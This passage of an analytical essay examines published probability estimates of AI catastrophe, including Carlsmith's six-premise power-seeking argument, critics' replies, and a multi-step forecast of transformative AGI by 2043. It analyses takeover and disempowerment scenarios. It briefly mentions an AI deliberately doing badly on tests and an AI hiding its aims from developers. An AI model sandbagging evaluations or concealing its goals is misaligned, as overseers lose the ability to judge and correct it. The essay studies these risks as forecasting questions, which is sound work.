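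The experts also estimated each step on the assumption that the previous step had succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that they don't need to mention the steps before that one, because an attack fails if any step fails. This works only if "the previous step succeeded" means that every earlier step succeeded too. An expert who pictures only the previous step may forget that an attacker who has passed five defenses is probably skilled, or that the target is probably weak.

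Finally, the simulation draws every factor from the same expert before moving on to another, which Bates's simulation did not do. An expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about them all, and this method preserves that correlation.

The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses. Murray and colleagues didn't simply multiply the best guesses, because people tend to report the value they think most likely, and multiplying such values gives neither the mean nor the median of the product. The difference was large in the ransomware model, which used estimates from nine human experts. The mean damage with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

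Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the model still doesn't connect the number of attackers with the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the number of attackers is equally likely to be 100 or 300, and each attacker makes one attempt. If the two are independent, we should expect 40 successful attacks. If they are always both low or both high, we should expect 50.

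Murray and colleagues also warn about a shared cause that would affect all nine models. If testers fail to bring out an AI's full ability, or the AI deliberately does badly on tests, every estimate will be too low. They expect this possibility, if included, to matter more than any other number in the models. The published results leave it out, and they call those results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

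### Error in the model itself

Distributions and networks deal with uncertainty inside a model, but the model itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X given a sound argument) × P(sound) + P(X given an unsound argument) × P(unsound)

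Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as leading journals do. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider that put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found that the analysis had wrongly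 treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, the same mistake Shapira saw in Robins's use of humanity's survival.

To estimate the chance that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts: the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculation. For an estimate of AI risk, an author might give a 90% chance that the theory of how AI systems acquire goals is adequate. If it is, there might be an 80% chance that the list of stages and routes is adequate too, and the arithmetic might have a 97% chance of being right. Multiplying these gives a 70% chance that the argument is sound. If the author would put the risk at 10% without the argument, the correction is:

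| Result of the model | After allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 66% |

The correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues say it hardly matters for moderate risks, and suggest it might change 10% to 10.001%. But they were considering arguments from physics with a small chance of error. With a 30% chance of error, even a 5% estimate changes noticeably.

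The 10% in this example is hard to justify, because it is the probability the author would give without the argument they trust most. They shouldn't use 50% merely because they don't know. If the model already has a row for "none of these" or an allowance for missing routes, the chance that the model is inadequate should cover only other errors, to avoid double counting.

A second argument can reduce the correction if it could still be right when the first is wrong. Two estimates that share a list of stages, or a theory of how AI acquires goals, don't support each other much, because a mistake in the shared part could make both wrong.

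### Whether to give a number at all

If the chance that the model is wrong is itself a guess, an author might reasonably wonder whether to publish a probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. One is to use the frequency of similar past events, but nothing like human extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgment. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, even the middle half of the answers from AI experts and superforecasters varied by a factor of at least 100.

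A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because success in predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Skill is also nearly impossible to measure for very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take around 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and around a trillion under the Brier score, both standard measures of accuracy. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 1% and one in a million, but a much weaker reason to distrust the difference between 5% and 50%.

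They suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on the question. They also note that scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report the mean, while the median may be closer to what we intuitively call their belief. But the mean is the right figure for making a decision, so reporting it isn't a bias.

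Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. One reader replied that, given the uncertainty, the risk could also be high, so governments should also check that their policies would help in that case. The reader added that Narayanan and Kapoor can't dismiss the forecasts as unreliable and still be confident that restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

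A more general reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs 1% of the loss from a catastrophe. If a government trying to minimize expected losses rejects it, the government is acting as if the safeguard would reduce the probability of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. If all serious estimates of the reduction fall on the same side of one percentage point, the government doesn't need a precise number. If they fall on both sides, rejecting the safeguard depends on a judgment about the risk as much as buying it does.

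This reply shows that governments can't avoid judging the risk, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable. It also doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point that, to act legitimately, a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits people's freedom. An author can partly answer that point by publishing the threshold, here one percentage point, so that people can argue about whether the evidence supports a figure above or below it.

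Lohn would report a "belief" and a "plausibility" alongside the probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. We know that at least one of the six sides has a star, so our belief in rolling a star is 17%. The three unseen sides could also have stars, which would make four in all, so the plausibility is 67%. The gap between the two numbers is our ignorance of the unseen sides. If we assume that those sides resemble the ones we have seen, the probability is 33%.

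The same p(doom) can therefore describe very different states of knowledge:

| | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Lohn suggests telling these experts apart by asking them to rate separately the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. The answers would show policymakers whose estimate new evidence should change most. But Lohn accepts that these ratings are also an attempt to quantify the unknowable, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities than with such ratings.

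Belief and plausibility also don't settle the decision when ignorance is large. If a safeguard costs 3% of the loss and would remove the whole risk, a policymaker would refuse it based on a belief of 0.1% but buy it based on a plausibility of 99.7%. To choose, they have to decide how much weight to give the possibilities in between, which again amounts to acting on a probability.

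## The checks applied to two published estimates of AI catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of six stages and put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Bentham's Bulldog later multiplied five and got 2.6%. Both knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, and both published enough of their reasoning for critics to check each stage. Some of the errors that critics allege are visible in the text, but for others the only evidence is that the critic would have chosen a different number.

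### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems, listed in the table as "advanced planners", also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

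| Premise, given the ones above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced planners | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
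| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The estimate leaves out people misusing AI, as well as kinds of misalignment that don't involve seeking power, so it isn't a p(doom) from all causes. It also depends on how likely advanced planners are to be possible by 2070. Someone who is sure they will be would get 7.9% from the other five numbers.

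In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. In the original, his low and high guesses for the premises gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind.

### Carlsmith's own warnings

Carlsmith warned readers that his method was open to all three errors in the multiple-stage fallacy: treating the premises as less correlated than they are, being reluctant to assign very high probabilities, and missing catastrophes that don't require every premise to be true.

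Carlsmith's written reasons show that he at least partly updated on the earlier premises. For example, he says that the chance of trillion-dollar failures "goes up a lot" once we assume strong incentives and hard alignment. But he seems to use one argument to lower two of the numbers. He gives the alignment premise only 40% partly because regulation, liability and the fear of a backlash would make developers reluctant to deploy systems they weren't sure about. He then gives the damage premise only 65% partly because developers would have strong incentives to prevent such failures. But that number is already conditional on dangerous systems looking attractive to deploy despite those incentives. Carlsmith may have allowed for this, since he also expects less responsible developers to go ahead anyway, but he doesn't say what the incentives add the second time.

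The report calls its estimate a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because its premises exclude some routes. Someone might build an advanced planner out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A developer might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. Less sophisticated systems might also seek power. Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for all such cases, which would bring the total to 6% or 7%.

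He also gives two reasons why the estimate could be too high. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and most of the people he discusses AI with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both when choosing the numbers, so lowering the 5% for these reasons would count them twice.

An appendix recasts the argument with three premises to test whether the number of premises matters:

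- advanced planners become possible and affordable (65%);
- given that, building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that look attractive (35%);
- given both, the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These multiply to 4.6%. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it does not assume strong incentives. The two figures are consistent if the alignment premise has a 15% chance when incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). But the short version covers every future the longer one does, plus others, so its total should be at least 5.1%. Raising the 20% to 23% would raise the total above 5.1%, so rounding probably explains the difference.

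The agreement between the two versions is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because Carlsmith tried to make all his numbers consistent and admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Soares's 77%

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed a draft and disagreed strongly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gives the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining chance of survival in his estimate comes from the possibility that advanced AI takes longer to arrive than he expects.

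Much of the disagreement is about warnings, a question that checking the arithmetic can't settle. Soares thinks that few AI systems will be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so progress may skip that stage. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID. In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith calls the COVID example "fairly compelling" but points to the strong public reaction to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

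Soares also objected that, with this method, someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will tend to get a final probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares worried that the numbers were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

That match proves little, because Carlsmith's probabilities have a geometric mean of 61% in the long version and 36% in the short one, so he wasn't just writing down something near 50% each time. Soares's own numbers are better evidence. As a check, he estimated all six premises and got 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Because he was certain about the incentives, both versions should have given him the same total, but the longer one came out eight percentage points lower. These are one person's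 hurried guesses, rounded to the nearest 5%, but the extra premises lowered the total even for a critic who was watching for the problem.

The appendix also restates the argument as reasons why things might turn out fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This may help readers who think that low probabilities always sound more careful. But as Soares pointed out, catastrophe still requires every premise, so any one reason is enough for safety. He wanted a list of things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070.

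Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. If it is certain to survive with all three and has an even chance otherwise, its chance of survival is 61%, well above 22.5% but still far below 95%. Soares had made up the numbers, so the gap doesn't show that Carlsmith was wrong. But an author who got such different answers from two of their own lists would need to explain why.

Carlsmith's general defense was that some claims do have many parts. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should get a very low probability. He would make a shared cause a separate premise where it connects the stages. In Nate Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested very fast progress or a generally incompetent civilization.

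He also told Soares that he had been considering revising the disempowerment premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage may be more closely connected to worlds where humanity loses control. This is the closest he came to conceding that he had updated too little. To reach 10% by changing that premise alone, he would have to raise it from 40% to 78%. Raising it to 60% and the damage premise to 80% would give 9.5%.

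### Lifland's complaint about framing

The forecaster Eli Lifland accepted the 65% for the first premise but gave higher numbers for most of the others, and got 30%. Lifland estimated a 35–40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI, including those that the six premises don't cover.

Lifland's main complaint was that the report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than on how it could reach a position where one is very unlikely. Players of strategy board games often similarly aim for a position from which they are confident of winning. For AI, the main developers might reach such a position by agreeing to slow down and being able to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system.

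The framing matters because the premises tend to make readers picture one AI system or one developer. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance of deploying a system that does enormous damage. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer does so is 64%. Someone picturing a typical developer could easily find that figure overconfident.

Carlsmith replied that he could say more in his report about the need to reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would bring in misuse and even risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the project, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent obvious catastrophes. A bias toward low estimates is plausible, but the complaint isn't evidence that it affected Carlsmith's.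 In his reasons for the damage premise, Carlsmith mentions the large number of developers and how much their caution varies.

### The superforecasters' reviews

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review the report. They first made estimates alone, then discussed them as a team and made their final updates in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's numbers and those of three other reviewers. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo are AI researchers who have worked at OpenAI.

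| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Aschenbrenner | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced planners are possible | 65% | 80% | 25% | 65% | 77% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% | 95% | 98% |
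| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 30% | 44% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 30% | 65% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their overall estimate was lower because they expected people to limit the damage and keep control, and because they were less sure that losing control would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that last question largely ethical and saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% on that question with his 95% would raise their overall estimate from 1% to about 2.4%.

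Their overall estimate is five times the product of their medians. The product of several medians can differ from the median of everyone's products, so this gap doesn't show that any of them was inconsistent. Kokotajlo's figures come from one person, so the gap between 44% and 65% needs another explanation. Kokotajlo was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and may have raised the total to correct for it or included other routes to catastrophe.

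In a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than double their other estimate of 1%, but the later date and the different definition of the technology could explain the gap.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response. He didn't find the written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters about the distant future. He had also already accounted for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. That last reason is sound, because an author who expected the disagreement should change their mind less on seeing it.

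### Correlations between reviewers

Besides the superforecasters, 12 people reviewed the report individually. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to 77% (Soares). The median was just under 3% and the mean was about 17%.

AronT, who argues that weak updating causes most of the error in chains like this one, calculated how strongly the reviewers' numbers for each pair of premises were correlated. Six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations were positive. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of getting at least 13 would be 0.4%. But that calculation assumes the correlations are independent, and they aren't, because each premise appears in five pairs. AronT also left out one reviewer and spread Soares's three numbers evenly over the six premises, which made Soares's numbers for several of them look alike. AronT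 admitted that they might have left the result out of the post if it had pointed the other way.

Another calculation, using the ten reviewers who gave a number for every premise (counting Soares's quick check), shows roughly how large the effect is. Multiplying each person's own six numbers and averaging the ten products gives 17%. Averaging the ten numbers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6%. The first figure is more than twice as high because people who gave high probabilities to some premises tended to give them to others too. For the same reason, readers of "Dissolving AI Risk" objected to mixing different people's answers.

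These correlations show that reviewers have generally optimistic or pessimistic outlooks, not that the stages depend on one another in the world. Two reviewers might both believe that hard alignment has no effect on whether people can contain AI, but one might give both premises 90% and the other might give both 20%. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, although both think the events are independent. Ten other reviewers might all believe that hard alignment makes containment much more likely to fail, and all give the same numbers as one another. Their answers would show no correlation because they wouldn't vary.

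The correlations still matter to an author who isn't sure which outlook is right, because early stages that come true are evidence for the outlook of the people who expected them. Carlsmith made a similar distinction. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds, so the most plausible link between those premises was the possibility that "Eliezer is right about stuff".

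Giving even a little weight to the pessimists' view can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an author gives 10% weight to the view that advanced planners, once possible, have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, and 90% weight to Carlsmith's original numbers. With a 65% chance that advanced planners are possible by 2070, the combined estimate is 10.5%. The author should make this adjustment only if the original numbers don't already include some deference to pessimists.

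### Which errors affect the 5%

| Possible error | Evidence | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out routes | Shown, and acknowledged in the report | Too low, by one or two points on Carlsmith's guess |
| Updating too little on earlier premises | Alleged by Soares, and partly accepted for disempowerment | Too low |
| Using too many premises | Alleged; the three-premise version wasn't an independent test | Too low |
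| Picturing one developer instead of many | Alleged by Lifland | Too low |
| Counting developers' caution twice | Suggested by the stated reasons, but not shown | Too low |
| Talking mainly to people who worry about AI | Acknowledged, but its effect is unknown | Too high |

Most of these errors would make 5% too low, but the only one the estimate certainly makes is leaving out some routes to catastrophe, and Carlsmith thought those routes added little to the probability. The superforecasters knew about the fallacy and considered the same premises, yet gave a much lower figure. To show that 5% is far too low, a critic therefore has to argue about the damage and disempowerment premises.

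### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog's estimate appears in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if people built it with anything like current methods. The review disagrees that this is nearly certain, and calculates the risk from misaligned AI as follows:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

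The five stages, in order, are that people build superintelligent agents, current training fails, later alignment methods fail, no shutdown follows a near miss, and an AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The 2.6% estimate has no clear date. When Harms asked about the 90%, Bentham's Bulldog explained that it covers any time up to the very distant future. The separate 8% for misuse and other AI catastrophes covers only "the near future", so adding it to the 2.6% mixes different periods. The 2.6% is about half of Carlsmith's 5%, even though it covers a much longer period.

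Bentham's Bulldog answers the charge of weak updating by saying that every number is already conditional. In the review, the probability for the final stage assumes that people have built superintelligence, that they haven't aligned it, and that no near miss has stopped it. Harms also wrote out the conditions for all five stages, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed with the wording. So multiplying the numbers is valid, and the remaining question is whether each number is right for its conditions.

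### Arguments used again at the next stage

Harms had the strongest case on the two alignment stages. The review gives a 70% chance that current training will be enough. It mainly discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and argues that today's models seem friendly and their written reasoning looks harmless. It then gives a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will work if current training fails. Its reasons for the second figure include directing AI's drives through reinforcement learning, training it in many environments and reading its written reasoning.

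That step in the chain is already conditional on this kind of training having failed. Harms called the reuse of reinforcement learning "a classic violation". The written reasoning has the same problem, because if it had reliably shown whether models were aligned, developers would probably have noticed the failure and corrected it.

Other reasons on the list aren't repetitions. Researchers might learn to interpret what happens inside a model, build a lie detector, or use AI to help with alignment research, though Harms doubted that these would work in time. A reader can therefore see from the argument that some of the reasons overlap, but not how large the resulting error is. Bentham's Bulldog might still think 70% is right because of the remaining reasons.

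Harms suggested merging the two stages, which gives alignment a 91% chance of succeeding one way or another (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). An author who wouldn't give 91% when asked directly should reconsider the separate numbers. A direct answer of 80%, for example, would raise the total from 2.6% to 5.8%.

Harms would go further and use only two stages, whether people build superintelligence and whether it turns out fine if they do. That removes most chances to count an argument twice. But as Carlsmith warned, using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

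### Shutdown and the final stage

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance that people would shut AI down after a near miss, citing the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Harms replied that countries didn't close all their nuclear plants, and still build new ones. Governments might also respond to an AI disaster by taking over the research and racing one another.

To show that 60% was too high, Harms listed five things that must happen. The AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and they then have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. Using 33% instead of 60% would raise the total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

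But this argument has the weaknesses that Harms criticized in the original. The five conditions are probably connected, since people frightened enough to notice the danger are more likely to unite against it. A permanent ban may be unnecessary if a long pause gives researchers time to solve alignment. The 80% is a round number applied to every step, so the 33% is no better supported than the 60%.

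Harms also noticed that a global ban appears in two places, as a reason people might never build superintelligence and as the way they would stop a dangerous system after a near miss. A ban prompted by a weaker AI would come before anyone built superintelligence, so it belongs only in the first stage. The overlap can't matter much, because the first stage lowers the total by only a tenth. Removing that stage completely would raise the estimate from 2.6% to 2.9%.

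For the final stage, Bentham's Bulldog doubted that intelligence alone could defeat humanity, and suggested that AI might need to run experiments it couldn't hide. Harms answered that this stage already assumes superintelligence exists and nobody has stopped it. Such an AI would probably have money, human helpers and access to laboratories. This is a fair example of possible weak updating, but correcting it would change the result little, because even raising the final stage to 100% would bring the total only to 3.2%.

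### Routes to catastrophe and safety that the estimate leaves out

Besides misuse, Harms named routes that the five stages may not cover. Even if most superintelligent systems were aligned, a single rogue one could threaten humanity with a weapon that could kill everyone. People could also gradually lose power to AI, or give up much of what makes them human to compete with it. Gradual loss of power might belong with misuse in the separate 8%, but the rogue system is a misalignment risk and so should count toward the 2.6%. In the wording that Bentham's Bulldog approved, current training succeeds if "the large majority" of AI systems are aligned and pose no existential threat. An author could easily judge whether most systems would be aligned and forget the exceptions.

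The estimate could also leave out ways to survive. Dung gives the example of a future with many competing AI systems, where each might prevent the others from taking over. If this has a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else has failed, and the final stage doesn't already include it, the estimate falls to 2.1%.

The review says the estimate might also be too low because several people whom Bentham's Bulldog respects think the risk is much higher. One of them, the researcher Carl Shulman, puts it at 20%. Giving that figure a weight of 10% would raise the estimate from 2.6% to 4.3%. Bentham's Bulldog considered this kind of adjustment but thought that uncertainty about each step would still lead to roughly the same answer. There is still a reason to adjust, because someone like Shulman may have a better understanding of several steps at once.

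### The commenters' corrections

Commenters also found mistakes in Harms's reply. Harms had used much of the section on current training to argue that RLHF in particular couldn't produce aligned AI. The commenter 1a3orn pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" as shorthand for roughly today's methods, which also include training on feedback from other AI models. Harms accepted this and added a note that much of the section might therefore fail. Another commenter thought Harms's reading was reasonable because the review used the term inconsistently.

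The correction weakens Harms's case against the 70% for current training, because showing that RLHF alone is inadequate no longer shows that current methods are inadequate. But it strengthens the charge of reusing arguments, because if the earlier stage covers everything developers now do, its failure rules out more of the hopes listed at the next stage.

1a3orn also objected that Harms had changed the standard. Harms began by criticizing models for flattering users and behaving badly, but then asked whether Anthropic's Claude had the correct views on hard questions in moral philosophy. 1a3orn argued that an AI doesn't need to solve ethics to avoid causing a catastrophe. Harms agreed in part, but thought AI should meet a higher standard than people because it may gain much more power. 1a3orn's standard is the right one for this estimate, because this stage concerns only whether training prevents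 catastrophe.

Harms had also described Bentham's Bulldog as more confident than the average expert that things will be fine. A commenter replied that the median estimate in a large survey of AI experts was 5%, not far from 2.6%, and that expert forecasters gave less than 1%. So the 2.6% isn't unusual enough to count as evidence of a mistake. Harms thinks that anyone who gives less than 5%, assuming that people build superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. On that assumption, Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give 2.9%, and raising the chance that later alignment methods fail from 30% to 52% would raise that to 5%.

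### How much the disputed numbers matter

The table changes only the two numbers that Harms attacked most effectively:

| Chance that later alignment methods fail | Chance that people don't shut AI down | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 5.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 7.8% |

Neither 60% figure is extreme, but together they triple the estimate. They are also easier to defend as a pair than separately, because if alignment has failed twice, the AI may be good at hiding its aims, which would make a clear near miss less likely.

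| Possible error | Evidence | Effect on the 2.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing arguments about current training | Shown in the stated reasons, but its size is unknown | Too low |
| Updating too little at the shutdown and final stages | Alleged | Too low |
| Counting a global ban twice | Plausible from the wording | Too low, by 0.3 points at most |
| Leaving out a single rogue AI | Plausible from the wording | Too low |
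| Leaving out misuse | Not an error, because the estimate covers only misalignment | Too low if used as a p(doom) from all causes |
| Leaving out ways to survive | Possible | Too high |

Harms therefore showed a flaw in the reasoning without showing that 2.6% is wrong. Bentham's Bulldog could test the number by removing every reason for optimism that depends on current training, then re-estimating the chance that later methods work. If that chance is still 70%, reusing the arguments did not affect the estimate. If it falls to 40%, the estimate doubles to 5.2% with every other number unchanged.

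## The checks applied to forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

Carlsmith's first premise, that advanced planners become possible by 2070, is a forecast of when a technology arrives. People often build such forecasts from parts too, either by multiplying the probabilities of steps that must all happen by a certain date or by adding up how long each step will take. A cause that affects several steps changes the results of the two methods differently.

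### Ten steps to a 0.4% chance

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, multiplies ten probabilities to reach its estimate. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

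| Step, given the ones above it | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past the date | 70% | 90% |
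| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The 16% has the largest effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AGI that needs as much computing as a human brain would cost at least $250,000 an hour to run on 2023 chips, and that this cost had to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better chips to cut the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. The rest of the reduction would have to come from AGI that needs far less computing than a brain.

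The paper's own figures imply a probability above 16% for this step. It gives a 50% chance that chips improve about tenfold, in which case AGI must need at most a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing (a 20% chance). It gives a 40% chance that chips improve about a hundredfold, in which case a thousandth is enough (a 30% chance). These two cases add up to 22%, and the less likely ones bring the total to about 26%. The 16% comes from a table that seems to leave out combinations costing almost exactly $25. Including them would raise the final estimate only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

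### The defense that the numbers are conditional

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, cited Silver's forecast as an example, and asked whether their own framework was "a trick". They answered that their steps were general enough to cover every plausible route, and that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps having happened. This conditioning raised some probabilities, because they expected companies in a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today. It lowered others, because they also expected more regulation and a greater risk of war as rival governments felt threatened.

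They handle a shared cause well in the step for chips and power. They gave a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of building enough power plants, which multiply to 29%. But if AGI needs little computing, it needs few chips and little power, so they estimated the chance of having enough of both for each possible computing requirement and got 46%.

They seem to have taken less account of the step before it. In the table behind the 16%, AGI needs no more than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computing in nearly two thirds of the successful cases. Yet the next step gives equal weight to seven possible requirements, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to more than a billion. They kept the largest requirements partly because training might take far more computing than running the finished system. But the $25 is supposed to include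 the cost of training, so success at the cost step should make those cases less likely too. Dropping the two largest requirements would raise the 46% to 64%.

The conditions also don't specify when the earlier steps happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave the last five steps a combined probability of 38% because they expected AGI to arrive near the end of the period, if at all, when even a short delay would miss the deadline. If the same risks were spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of getting through the first five years would be 78%. The paper advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower these risk estimates substantially.

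As a further defense, they applied the framework to 2100 and got 41%. This shows that multiplying ten probabilities doesn't always produce a tiny result, but not that the 2043 probabilities are properly conditioned on the earlier steps. Most of the 2100 probabilities are so close to 100% that updating on earlier steps could hardly raise them.

### Which steps are necessary and which share a cause

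Under the paper's definition, robots are necessary because much human work is physical. Someone interested in AI that can do any desk job should set the robot step to 100%, as the paper suggests for any step a reader considers unnecessary.

Several other steps may also be unnecessary for estimating p(doom). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a superintelligent AI might destroy humanity with a single exceptional act, and that the cost of its labor would then be irrelevant. But they conclude that the risk of extinction won't become pressing within 20 years. The 0.4% doesn't support that conclusion, because it is so small mostly due to the requirement that AI be cheap and widespread.

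The most important shared cause is AI that speeds up its own development, which could bring better algorithms, cheaper computing, better robots and faster construction all at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this unlikely before AGI was cheap. They pointed out that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped people design better computers, but neither led to explosive growth. They also argued that research is limited more by a lack of money than by a lack of smart people.

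If there is a 10% chance that AI speeds up research enough to give each of the five technical steps a 90% probability, the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 rises to 2.6%. That is more than six times the paper's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from that one possibility. For steps that are very closely connected, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" recommends keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical steps gives a total of 6%, which is the 16% probability of the least likely step multiplied by the 38% probability of avoiding derailment.

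### What has changed since 2023

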